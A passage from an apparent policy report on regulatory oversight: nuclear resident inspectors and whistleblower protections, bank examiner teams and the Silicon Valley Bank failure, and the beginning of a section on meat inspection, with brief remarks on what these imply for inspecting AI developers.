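The NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, lets the agency penalize the plant as well. It also bans employment agreements that discourage workers from talking to the NRC. Zambito (2024) reported in *Feds* that the NRC had cited Holtec, which owns the closed Indian Point plant in New York, over severance agreements that could discourage former employees from testifying against it. A plant owner is also responsible for retaliation by its contractors. Utility Dive describes a case in which a contractor for the utility PSEG fired a security manager who had raised concerns about staffing. A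 jury awarded the manager $400,000, and the NRC held PSEG responsible.

Bank employees have narrower protection under 12 USC 1831j. It covers people who tell a federal banking agency or the Attorney General about possible lawbreaking or serious mismanagement, and it lets them sue if the bank retaliates. It does not protect an employee who complains only to a manager.

These laws help after an employer retaliates, but fear can keep people quiet before that happens. The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" for a workplace where a group of employees is reluctant to report problems. Workers sometimes tell inspectors about one, and the NRC then warns the owner, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). Finding out how widespread the fear is can take many interviews. Inspectors spoke to more than 75 employees at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, according to the Tampa Bay Times'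 *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns* (2025).

In October 2026 the NRC sent Holtec a warning of this kind about Palisades, a Michigan plant that the company is trying to restart. Three inspectors, including a senior resident inspector, produced the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-Up Inspection Report* (2026). They found that most employees felt free to raise safety concerns, but that people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated for fear of retaliation. Quality assurance staff are there to find faults, so their hesitation is especially worrying. Managers could have seen signs of trouble in the plant's own records, and their attempts to fix it had not worked.

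The inspectors found no violations, and the letter imposed no fine. The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter, hire independent evaluators and submit a plan within 30 days. It also wrote that other checks kept the plant safe and that the problem should not affect the restart. The restart continued, according to *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026).

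The NRC (2026) calls this a "chilling effect letter". It works mainly through publicity and the prospect of closer inspection, which may not be enough. Palisades had similar trouble under an earlier owner. In Michigan Public's *Former Palisades workers claim retaliation for raising concerns* (2014), former workers accused managers of lying to regulators about their attempts to fix it.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

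Firms also worry about who else will see what they tell a regulator. Courts normally let a client keep its lawyers' advice out of a lawsuit, a protection known as privilege, but a client who shows the advice to an outsider usually loses this protection. Under 12 USC 1828(x), enacted in 2006, a bank can give its examiners a frank legal memo about a faulty product and still refuse to give it to a customer who sues. The law does not settle whether examiners can force the bank to hand over the memo.

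No equivalent law covers nuclear plants or AI developers, and most federal appeals courts have refused to create such an exception. An AI developer that showed its lawyers' analysis to a government inspector might therefore have to show it to anyone suing the company. This would be a strong reason to keep lawyers' work from inspectors.

Bank supervision has its own secrecy rules. The OCC treats its examination reports as government property, and a bank may not publish them without permission. The reports are also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In court, bank regulators can usually withhold their opinions of a bank, though a judge can order disclosure for a good enough reason.

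The secrecy that encourages banks to be candid also hid the OCC's concerns about Wells Fargo from the public. The OCC sent the bank five warnings about its sales practices in June 2015, but customers and shareholders did not learn of them until after the scandal broke in September 2016. They could read the allegations in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but not the regulator's assessment of them.

By contrast, the NRC made its letter to Holtec public and plans to publish the reply. It asked Holtec to leave out private, proprietary and security-sensitive details where possible, or to supply a redacted copy. Banks have a better case for secrecy than nuclear plants because their depositors might flee. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers. They do have trade secrets and security weaknesses to protect, but a regulator could redact those and publish the rest.

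## Daily observation by resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

Resident inspectors let the NRC rely less on a nuclear plant's own records, because they can watch the work itself.

### From two inspectors to every plant

In June 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a trial that stationed two inspectors near nuclear plants, each covering two sites (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*). The trial ended in 1976, and the NRC judged it a success. Volgenau told the commissioners in 1977 that the two inspectors had used their time better than visiting inspectors, knew more about the state of the plants and got records more easily. The plants had also paid more attention to the rules. The NRC had noticed no loss of objectivity in the inspectors, but there were only two of them, and the agency was evaluating its own trial.

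The NRC's commissioners approved full-time resident inspectors in 1977, and the agency began sending them to 20 sites. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) describes "extreme pressure" on the NRC to expand the programme faster than it had planned. According to the NRC, residents were working at 53 reactor sites by March 1980, including 13 still under construction. A year later, every operating plant had a resident inspector.

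The rush caused problems. Residents got seven days on a control-room simulator, while trainee operators got two or three months. Residents estimated that they spent 20 to 25% of their time on clerical work. Some lost six to eight hours a week collecting their mail from a distant post office, because the NRC worried that a plant might tamper with letters delivered to the site.

The NRC had also not settled what role residents should play. GAO asked officials what a resident should do if, during an accident, they noticed that a safety valve was open when it should be closed. Some thought the resident should only observe, while others thought the resident should at least speak up. All agreed that the resident should never take over the controls.

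### The price of an extra hour

Volgenau's paper, SECY-77-138A, compared five ways of inspecting plants and forecast what each would need in 1981. The last column below shows each option's extra cost per extra hour inspectors would spend on site, both relative to the old system.

| Option | Staff | Yearly cost | Hours on site | Cost per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors only (the old system) | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 | – |
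| Inspectors living near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 | $182 |
| A full-time resident at every site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 | $62 |
| Inspectors at operating plants around the clock | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 | $37 |
| Full-time residents, plus an inspector always in each control room | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 | $33 |

The staff chose full-time residents over round-the-clock presence, although the extra hours looked inexpensive. Round-the-clock presence would have added 450,000 hours for another $11.5 million, or about $26 an hour.

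The bargain is smaller than it looks. Every option except the old system also included 157 people for special inspection teams, who would travel the country but spend only about 41,000 hours a year at plants. These teams account for most of the 222 extra staff in the option the NRC chose. Residents added fewer staff because they would take over work from visiting specialists, whose numbers would fall from 370 to 275. The fairest comparison is between the cluster option and full-time residents, since both include the special teams, and it also gives a price of about $26 an hour. Residents' time therefore cost roughly the same per hour however much the NRC bought, so the more important question was how inspectors would use it.

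The staff thought inspectors would not do much at night because plants scheduled most tests and repairs for the day shift, when one full-time resident could see all the important ones. Volgenau estimated that full-time residents would increase direct observation and measurement eightfold, and that round-the-clock coverage would add only modestly to this. Round-the-clock coverage would also take 263 more people, many of them in dull jobs that good inspectors would leave. If an inspector sat permanently in the control room, operators might wait for the inspector's opinion in an emergency when they should be acting.

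This reasoning works for scheduled maintenance but less well for accidents and misconduct. The Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning, but GAO still agreed with the NRC, because a resident could reach the plant from home within minutes and would only be relaying information. Peach Bottom is a harder case. Its operators slept on duty, particularly on the night shift, and the NRC learned of it from a tip. An inspector there every night would probably have found out sooner, and might have deterred the operators from sleeping at all.

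NRC staff openly said they thought the option the agency chose posed the greatest risk of the five to inspectors' objectivity. A lone resident would have only plant employees for company, while inspectors in a larger group could at least monitor each other. The NRC planned to counter this risk with careful recruitment, visits from other inspectors and regular transfers, and it later put at least two residents at each plant.

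### A resident's day

A typical day includes a visit to the control room, where the resident reads the operators' log and watches them work. The log might record that a pump tripped overnight or that a backup generator is out of service. The NRC also has residents come in on some nights and weekends, so plant staff cannot assume they are unobserved at those times.

Next the resident might walk through part of the plant. At a backup cooling system, the resident checks that valves and switches are in the positions needed during an accident. The system may sit unused for months, so a wrongly closed valve can go unnoticed until the system is needed. Residents also look for fire hazards, since fires inside the plant account for a large part of the risk of damage to the reactor core.

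During maintenance, the resident inspector checks whether crews follow their instructions and whether plant staff have noticed jobs that are riskier when done together. For example, taking one pump apart is usually safe if another can do its job, but less so if somebody is testing the other pump's power supply at the same time.

Reading the plant's records of its own problems may be the most useful part of a resident inspector's day. Every plant keeps a list of these problems, from burnt-out lamps to cracked pipes, and records what it did about each. Residents read these corrective-action records to see whether the plant has played down a problem or keeps fixing the same one. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists 972 findings over ten years under the procedure for checking this work, more than under any other. Twelve were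 serious enough to bring extra inspection, and none of those came from the team that visited every two years to examine how the plant dealt with its problems. Inspectors were more likely to find serious faults in their everyday work and in follow-ups of particular problems, though these figures do not separate residents from visiting inspectors.

Residents are generalists who depend on specialists elsewhere. Lochbaum reported that in a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, only 52% said they got timely, high-quality technical help with regulatory questions. When Lochbaum briefly taught at the NRC's training centre, one student had spent 30 years working on one of the two main types of American reactor, but the NRC had assigned this person to the other type.

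### From an oil leak to a coloured finding

Suppose a resident sees oil under a backup cooling pump. The resident tells the plant, which has to decide whether the pump would still work in an emergency and fix whatever is wrong. The resident checks that decision. The next steps depend on the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000 to inspect and grade plants.

The NRC treats a broken part as a finding only if the resident shows that the plant fell short of a requirement or standard it should have met, perhaps because a mechanic fitted the wrong seal. The resident then decides whether the problem is minor. Until 2026, a leak that did no harm could count as more than minor if it might have led to something worse. Inspectors disagreed about such cases, and some NRC regions recorded far more low-level findings than others.

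Under the new rules, a fault in backup safety equipment counts as more than minor only if it had an actual effect, such as leaving a pump unable to run. If a pump leaked but still worked, the leak is minor. The plant must still repair it, but the public inspection report will usually not mention it.

If the pump could not have run, the NRC grades the finding. Inspectors answer a set of questions and either grade it green, meaning very low safety significance, or send it to risk analysts. The analysts estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. White covers increases up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher.

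A green finding leads to a repair and little else. Worse grades lead to extra inspections, and the NRC combines them with the plant's performance figures to place each reactor in one of five categories. Reactors in the top category get only the normal inspection programme, while those in the bottom category are not allowed to operate. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and the other five in the second, according to NucNet.

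The grades make it harder for an inspector to be lenient with a plant whose staff are friendly, but they measure how dangerous a fault was rather than how badly people behaved. Careless work that happens to do little damage gets a green grade. A plant can also have good grades because nobody has found its worst fault yet.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the hot, high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to keep the core cool.

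The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the hole grew. They could not look at the lid while the reactor was running, and even when it shut down for refuelling, about every two years, a structure above the lid hid much of it. But there were other signs. During refuelling in 2000, plant staff photographed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Filters in the air monitors around the reactor clogged so fast that staff changed them as often as every other day, instead of the normal once a month.

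The GAO concluded in 2004 that the residents had known about the deposits on the lid and the clogged filters. They did not realize how serious these could be, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognized the danger. The NRC also considered the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, and therefore asked it fewer questions.

In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators what they knew about their own. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling. In letters that autumn, FirstEnergy made false and misleading statements to the NRC about its past inspections, leaving out how much of the lid the deposits had covered. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but they dropped it and let the reactor run until February.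 The NRC's inspector general found that they had done so largely to spare the company expense, which the NRC's chairman disputed.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and the company paid $28 million the next year to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two of its engineers of misleading the NRC and acquitted a contractor. The engineers got probation. An NRC hearing board later lifted the agency's ban on one of them because it was not convinced he had known the statements were false.

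The lies probably kept the reactor running for some weeks longer, but the NRC had already missed the corrosion for years. The agency's own task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed FirstEnergy for neglecting safety, and the NRC and the industry for failing to follow up on what they already knew about leaks of this kind. The NRC had also failed to put together the information it had about the plant. The agency graded the finding red in 2003, when the reactor had already been shut for a year.

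Davis-Besse was a serious failure of resident inspection, though it perhaps doesn't discredit the idea of having people on site. The residents came across the evidence because they were at the plant, as Volgenau had hoped. But they lacked the knowledge to interpret it, or a habit of taking anything odd to someone who could, so more hours at the plant would not necessarily have helped.

### Fewer hours, but the same two residents

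The cuts of March 2026 fall mostly on the specialists. The staff planned a 38% reduction from a baseline of 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, which was only slightly below the 2,165 hours of 2000. A more detailed NRC count, which starts from 2,018 hours, breaks down the planned reductions.

| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
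| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Plants' own problem-solving, performance figures and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total includes savings the NRC had already made in 2025. It also includes the security cuts, which the commissioners approved separately in April, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

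Residents' own baseline work would shrink by 232 hours a year. They would spend some of that time helping with engineering inspections (40 to 80 hours) and with subjects such as emergency planning and security (about 60 hours), which visiting specialists used to cover. The rest would be a reserve for when something went wrong.

NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the plan on March 25 with some changes. The staff had wanted to abolish the team that examines how plants deal with their own problems, but the commissioners kept a smaller team that visits every three years. They also cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. These had averaged 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners made it every three years, or about 58 hours a year, a cut of almost four-fifths. The NRC still gives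 the overall reduction as 38%, the figure from before these changes.

The staff argued that plants had become much safer. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings graded worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the 15 years before. Closures of old reactors explain little of this, since the declines are essentially the same per reactor. The staff also argued that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little.

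Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, voted for most of the plan but objected to that last argument as it applied to engineering. He wrote in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) that engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so one would expect most of their findings to be minor, and that their value becomes clear only in an emergency, when the equipment has to work. He wanted to keep these inspections annual. He also worried that residents would be overstretched and that the NRC would be reacting to problems it used to catch early. The staff conceded that with less inspection, they could be slower to discover early signs of trouble and might miss some hidden faults.

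Before the vote, Nilsen quoted Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, in the CNN story *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. Macfarlane thought the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator. An unnamed NRC employee said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that plants had missed. The employee expected the cuts to let some problems through, but not to cause a major accident. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the plan by saying that plants now ran their security, radiation and emergency programmes well.

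The NRC official who signed for the Midwest region, which includes Davis-Besse, also did not concur with the staff's paper. The paper mentions an internal objection to the new screening rules, but the NRC has not released that objection. In September, the two lawmakers whose letter the Senate Appropriations Committee published asked for all such objections and asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped.

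The NRC also has trouble finding enough people to keep two residents at each plant. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, down from nine in 2024, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*. The agency also rated itself red on completing its baseline inspections, blaming the shortfall on the government shutdown late in the year. Because resident posts were so hard to fill, it lengthened the maximum time a resident can stay at one plant, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). The specialists whom residents call on are leaving too. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) reports a net loss of about 500 NRC staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement.

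### Did residents make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants are almost certainly safer than they were in 2000. Several measures improved, including the number of reactor shutdowns, which is hard to fake. The size of the improvement is less certain, because part of the fall in serious findings came from a change in how the NRC grades security faults. Much of the rest came from plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous.

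It is much harder to show that residents contributed to the improvement. Every operating plant had a resident by 1981, nearly 20 years before these figures begin, so there are no plants without residents to compare. Because residents were present throughout the period, they are also unlikely to explain a change, unless their effects took decades to appear. Better maintenance and new equipment are more obvious explanations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to raise its own standards, is another.

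The NRC staff reasoned that plants now needed fewer inspection hours because their performance had improved a lot while hours had barely changed. But continued inspection may have caused the improvement, so the same figures do not show that it was unnecessary. The NRC acknowledges that it cannot determine exactly how many hours of inspection a given level of performance requires.

The NRC missed its best chance to measure the effect of resident inspectors, which came between 1978 and 1981, when some plants had them and others did not. The agency had set no goals for the programme, and GAO found that it had sent some inspectors wherever they were willing to go rather than to the worst plants. One resident reported 14 violations in a year and another reported two. Nobody could tell whether the second reported so few because the plant was well run, because the inspector had grown too friendly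 with its staff, or because the inspector was passing violations to colleagues in the regional office.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that inspectors find faults plants have missed or underrated. The twelve serious findings about plants' problem-solving are one example. No one knows whether catching such faults has ever prevented an accident.

The 2026 cuts will not provide a clean test either. Both residents are staying, so if safety gets worse, the more likely cause will be the loss of specialist inspections. The new screening rules will reduce the number of green findings whatever happens at the plants. The NRC plans to review the changes by December 2028, but serious events are now so rare that even a real decline in safety might not show up by then.

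## Examiner teams that judge how large banks are managed

Bank examiners spend most of their time reading reports and questioning people, because a bank's risks lie in its loans, its investments and its managers' decisions. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can check a valve by looking at it. The effect of bank examiners is easier to measure than that of nuclear inspectors, because some banks have had much more supervision than others, occasionally by accident.

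### Who is on the team

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks, oversees many of the largest US financial firms. Eisenbach and colleagues, who worked there, counted the staff it assigned to about a dozen of these firms in 2014. Each firm had a team of eight to 21 people, with an average of 12, plus an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. The OCC's teams were larger, with an average of 36 examiners, but they cover the national bank, while the Federal Reserve's teams cover its holding company. A group such as JPMorgan Chase has a team from each agency.

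On a New York Fed team, the leader deals with the firm's chief executive and board, the financial analysts deal with its chief financial officer, and other members follow particular businesses or the firm's operations. Before 2011, risk specialists moved from firm to firm, one project at a time. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed began assigning them to a single firm for long periods. It wanted its teams to understand how each firm made money as well as how it controlled risk.

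The same teams spent only about 55% of their hours at the firm in 2014, down from roughly 90% over the previous ten years, because the New York Fed was moving them into its own offices. Examiners could by then access a firm's internal systems remotely, and the New York Fed hoped that sitting together would help them share information and stay independent.

### A year of supervision

At the start of the year, a team identifies the main risks at its firm and writes a plan, which the firm does not see. For the largest firms, a national committee sets the final priorities.

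Most of the work after that is continuous monitoring. Examiners meet managers, sometimes with no fixed agenda, and read the same reports the managers use. They can ask for anything the firm produces, and they receive far more than they can study closely, so they look mainly for changes. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. They might also ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

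If something looks wrong, the team investigates informally or through a targeted examination. An examination has set stages, including a letter requesting information, a memo listing the questions to answer, a meeting to present the results and a written report. Teams often prefer to investigate informally because it is quicker.

Examiners sometimes ask many firms the same questions at once. In its 2016 annual review, for example, the Federal Reserve assessed whether 33 firms had enough capital to absorb losses. A team that knows only one bank may not realize that the bank's assumptions are unusually optimistic, but someone comparing all 33 should easily see it.

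The New York Fed used the equivalent of 189 full-time staff to supervise its largest firms in 2014. Only 25 of these went to examinations of single firms, 21 to informal investigations and 30 to comparisons across firms. The other 113 went to routine monitoring and all other work.

At the end of the year, the team proposes a rating, and officials compare the proposed ratings across all the largest firms. The Federal Reserve now grades large holding companies separately on capital, on liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when it is due) and on governance and controls. The grades run from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2". Examiners rate the banks themselves from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects, including management. Ratings are confidential, but a poor one can stop a firm from merging or opening branches.

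### From a concern to an order

Examiners most often respond to a weakness with a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice to the firm's directors that describes the weakness and gives a time frame for fixing it. They use the urgent version, a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA), for serious risks, serious breaches of the law or earlier criticisms that the firm has neglected. The firm usually writes a plan to fix the weakness, and examiners close the matter once they think the fix will last.

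If the firm does too little, the regulator can move to a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that often restricts the firm until it has dealt with the problem. The next step is a formal order, which has legal force. A firm that breaks one can face fines, limits on its growth or a requirement to sell part of its business. Supervisors can skip steps if a problem is serious enough. Eisenbach and colleagues' counts for the largest firms overseen from New York cover January 2011 to November 2014 and are rounded to the nearest ten.

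| Action | Number issued | Average age of those still open | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 1.7 years | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 1.8 years | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | 20 | 2.3 years | No |
| Formal order or penalty | 20 | 2.7 years | Usually |

That is roughly 125 MRAs and MRIAs per firm in under four years, and nearly half were still open at the end of that period. With so many, directors could easily lose track of which weaknesses might cause the firm to fail.

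### Checking the bank's own controls

According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), examiners used to visit a bank typically once a year and review the quality of its loans and other assets on a particular date. They found bad loans only after the bank had made them. In 1995 the Federal Reserve and the OCC announced that they would also assess how banks managed risk. Under this approach, the bank is responsible for finding and controlling its own risks, and supervisors check that it can do so.

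Twenty examiners cannot check millions of transactions, but they can check whether the bank's limits, risk models and internal auditors would catch a bad one. They can also criticize a weak control before it leads to losses. Examiners still test some transactions and assess the bank's capital and liquidity themselves.

The drawback of judging management is that a bank can have orderly committees and policies and still make one very large, bad bet. Examiners also depend on the bank's own models, and managers can change a model's assumptions more easily than they can change the bank's actual risks.

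### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

Supervisors give the most attention to the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful even if it makes banks safer. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) avoids this problem by studying an office move.

In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the bank for Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to cover nearly 500 associations. A separate staff of examiners, who checked the books but could not judge the value of loans,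 lost fewer people. Even so, examinations fell by 28%, and many shrank to visits of less than a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the roughly 170 federally chartered associations in those states with associations elsewhere under the same rules. After the move, the share of assets in riskier property investments rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the five states, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The associations there also grew 15 to 21% more. They reported healthier capital than before, but only by using accounting devices.

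The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, where oil mattered little, so the Texas oil boom and bust of these years is unlikely to explain the results. Similar commercial banks in the five states had other supervisors and showed no such change. It therefore seems very likely that the loss of supervision caused the extra risk-taking. The researchers also attribute about 24 additional failures, costing $5.4 billion, to the loss of supervision, but this estimate is much rougher. It appears to cover all of the nearly 500 associations, although the study measured risk-taking at only a third of them. The journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also concludes that less oversight led to riskier lending and raised the odds of failure.

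In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The growth in risk-taking stopped, although the visitors had no inside knowledge of the associations. This counts against the argument that supervisors need years of familiarity with one firm. Kandrac and Schlusche suspect that better-informed supervisors would have achieved more, but outsiders with authority can evidently achieve a lot where there has been almost no supervision.

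### More hours for the largest banks in a district

Hirtle and colleagues studied a smaller, more ordinary difference in supervision, which arises because each Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest banks in its own district. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of very large ones. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside their own district's top five.

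The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks had steadier earnings, and the share of their loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly was 15 to 25% lower. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. Risk fell more in downturns, when a failure would do most harm. The more heavily supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

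This evidence is weaker than the Dallas study's, because the largest bank in a region may be safer for other reasons, such as loyal customers or weak competitors. Hirtle and colleagues adjusted for several of these but could not rule them out. Still, the two studies used very different methods and got results in the same direction. Neither shows whether supervisors do better work at the bank than in their own offices.

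### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $50 billion in assets to more than $200 billion in roughly four years. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

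SVB had a state charter, so its main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, acting through the San Francisco Reserve Bank. The Federal Reserve later listed 31 MRAs and MRIAs that were open when the bank failed, excluding consumer matters. That was about three times as many as at similar banks, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*. Fifteen concerned technology, data or outside suppliers, and six concerned liquidity. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, specifically how the bank modelled it.

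| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank "Satisfactory" overall and "Strong" on liquidity |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; put off a downgrade for governance |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded management and governance; planned a memorandum of understanding |
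| November 2022 | Issued the finding on interest-rate models |
| December 2022 | Told senior officials that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession |
| January 2023 | Planned to downgrade the bank for interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

Some of the delay came from how the Federal Reserve sorted banks by size. SVB got a dedicated team only after its assets passed $100 billion in 2021. Until then, its examiners came mostly from a pool that handled smaller banks, and one person often covered liquidity, interest rates and investments. The hours they spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing quickly. The dedicated team, which had 15 full-time members by December 2022, found basic problems with liquidity in its first major examination.

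That team considered downgrading SVB in late 2021. But the previous team had rated the bank "Satisfactory" only months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence. Gathering it took until August 2022. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to prove their conclusions more thoroughly. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

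The supervisors also misjudged the liquidity problems they had found. They criticized how SVB managed liquidity but still thought it had enough. In response to their criticism, SVB built a better stress test, a calculation of how much cash it would need in a crisis. By the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the cash the test required by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The supervisors knew about this and planned to look into it in 2023. The better test had revealed the problem, but neither the bank nor its supervisors did enough about it. The supervisors could have ordered SVB to raise cash immediately, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's holding company).

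An order in late 2022 might have come too late, because SVB's bonds had already lost much of their value and selling them would have exposed the losses that later frightened its customers. An order in 2021 would have cost the bank far less, but supervisors would have had to impose it on a profitable bank they had just rated "Strong" on liquidity.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review. It blamed SVB's managers first, then the supervisors, and then a loosening of rules and supervision that began in 2018. The American Action Forum accepted the first two causes but put more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. The Federal Reserve conceded that the effect of the loosening was difficult to judge. Barr had been in office since July 2022, so the unfinished memorandum was at least partly a failure of the new leadership.

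Other reviewers criticized the pace more harshly. The GAO called supervision "inadequate" and found that it "lacked urgency", as JD Supra reported. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (OIG, 2023) found that supervision had not adapted as SVB grew. In 2011, the same office had reviewed 35 earlier bank failures and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time, according to the Federal Reserve. Yet the Federal Reserve's head office rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

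A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examinations had come to resemble management consulting, and that tougher supervision would not help unless examiners concentrated on core financial risks. The open findings at SVB give this criticism some support. Supervisors had written fifteen findings about technology and suppliers, but only one about the interest-rate risk that led to large losses on the bank's bonds.

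### A higher bar for criticism

Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, took a similar view. That autumn the Fed told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. In October, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve MRAs for breaches of banking law and for practices that could reasonably be expected to cause a bank material financial harm.

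Fewer findings would make the serious ones stand out. The proposal would probably have eliminated most of SVB's technology findings, but it might also have eliminated the liquidity findings of 2021. Supervisors still agreed in August 2022 that SVB's safety did not appear to be under threat, so a year earlier they might have struggled to show that its weak planning could cause material harm. The proposal does let examiners consider reasonably foreseeable conditions, which should include a rise in interest rates. Whether they could have issued the liquidity findings would have depended largely on how much proof their superiors demanded.

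In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large holding company with one "Deficient-1" grade out of three can count as "well managed". That grade also no longer creates a presumption of enforcement. Bowman argued that the old system labelled many firms as poorly managed even though they had plenty of capital and liquidity. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, opposed the change. The case of SVB strongly supports his position. In August 2022, seven months before SVB failed, its holding company received acceptable grades for capital and liquidity and a "Deficient-1" for governance. Under the new system it would have counted as well managed, although the separate rating of the bank itself would still have counted against the group.

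Bowman also announced a cut of about 30% in the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation staff in Washington, to around 350 people by the end of 2026. The dedicated teams work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cut does not directly affect them. It could speed up decisions, since SVB's memorandum had to pass through two Washington departments as well as the San Francisco Reserve Bank and the state regulator. But Barr warned that the cut would make supervisors slower to act. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff had already shrunk by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banks' assets grew by 37%.

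## Inspectors who can stop production in meat and poultry plants

A meat inspector who sees manure on a carcass can stop the line in seconds, whereas bank supervisors can spend months drafting an agreement, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. The plant cannot lawfully keep operating without the inspector.

### From the pen to the mark

An inspector first looks over the live animals, usually in their pens, and sets aside any that seem ill. The plant must slaughter these separately, and inspectors examine their carcasses more carefully.

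After slaughter, inspectors traditionally stand at fixed points along the line and check each animal's head, organs and carcass by sight, touch and smell for signs of disease such as tumours, inflammation and parasites. The North Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Swine Inspection Procedures* (2026) sets out the routine for a pig in 14 steps, such as turning over the lungs and the liver to see both sides. If the carcass looks normal, the inspector passes it and it gets the federal mark of inspection, without which the plant can't sell it. If it looks abnormal, the inspector holds it for a vet, and FSIS condemns any carcass or part that is unfit to eat.

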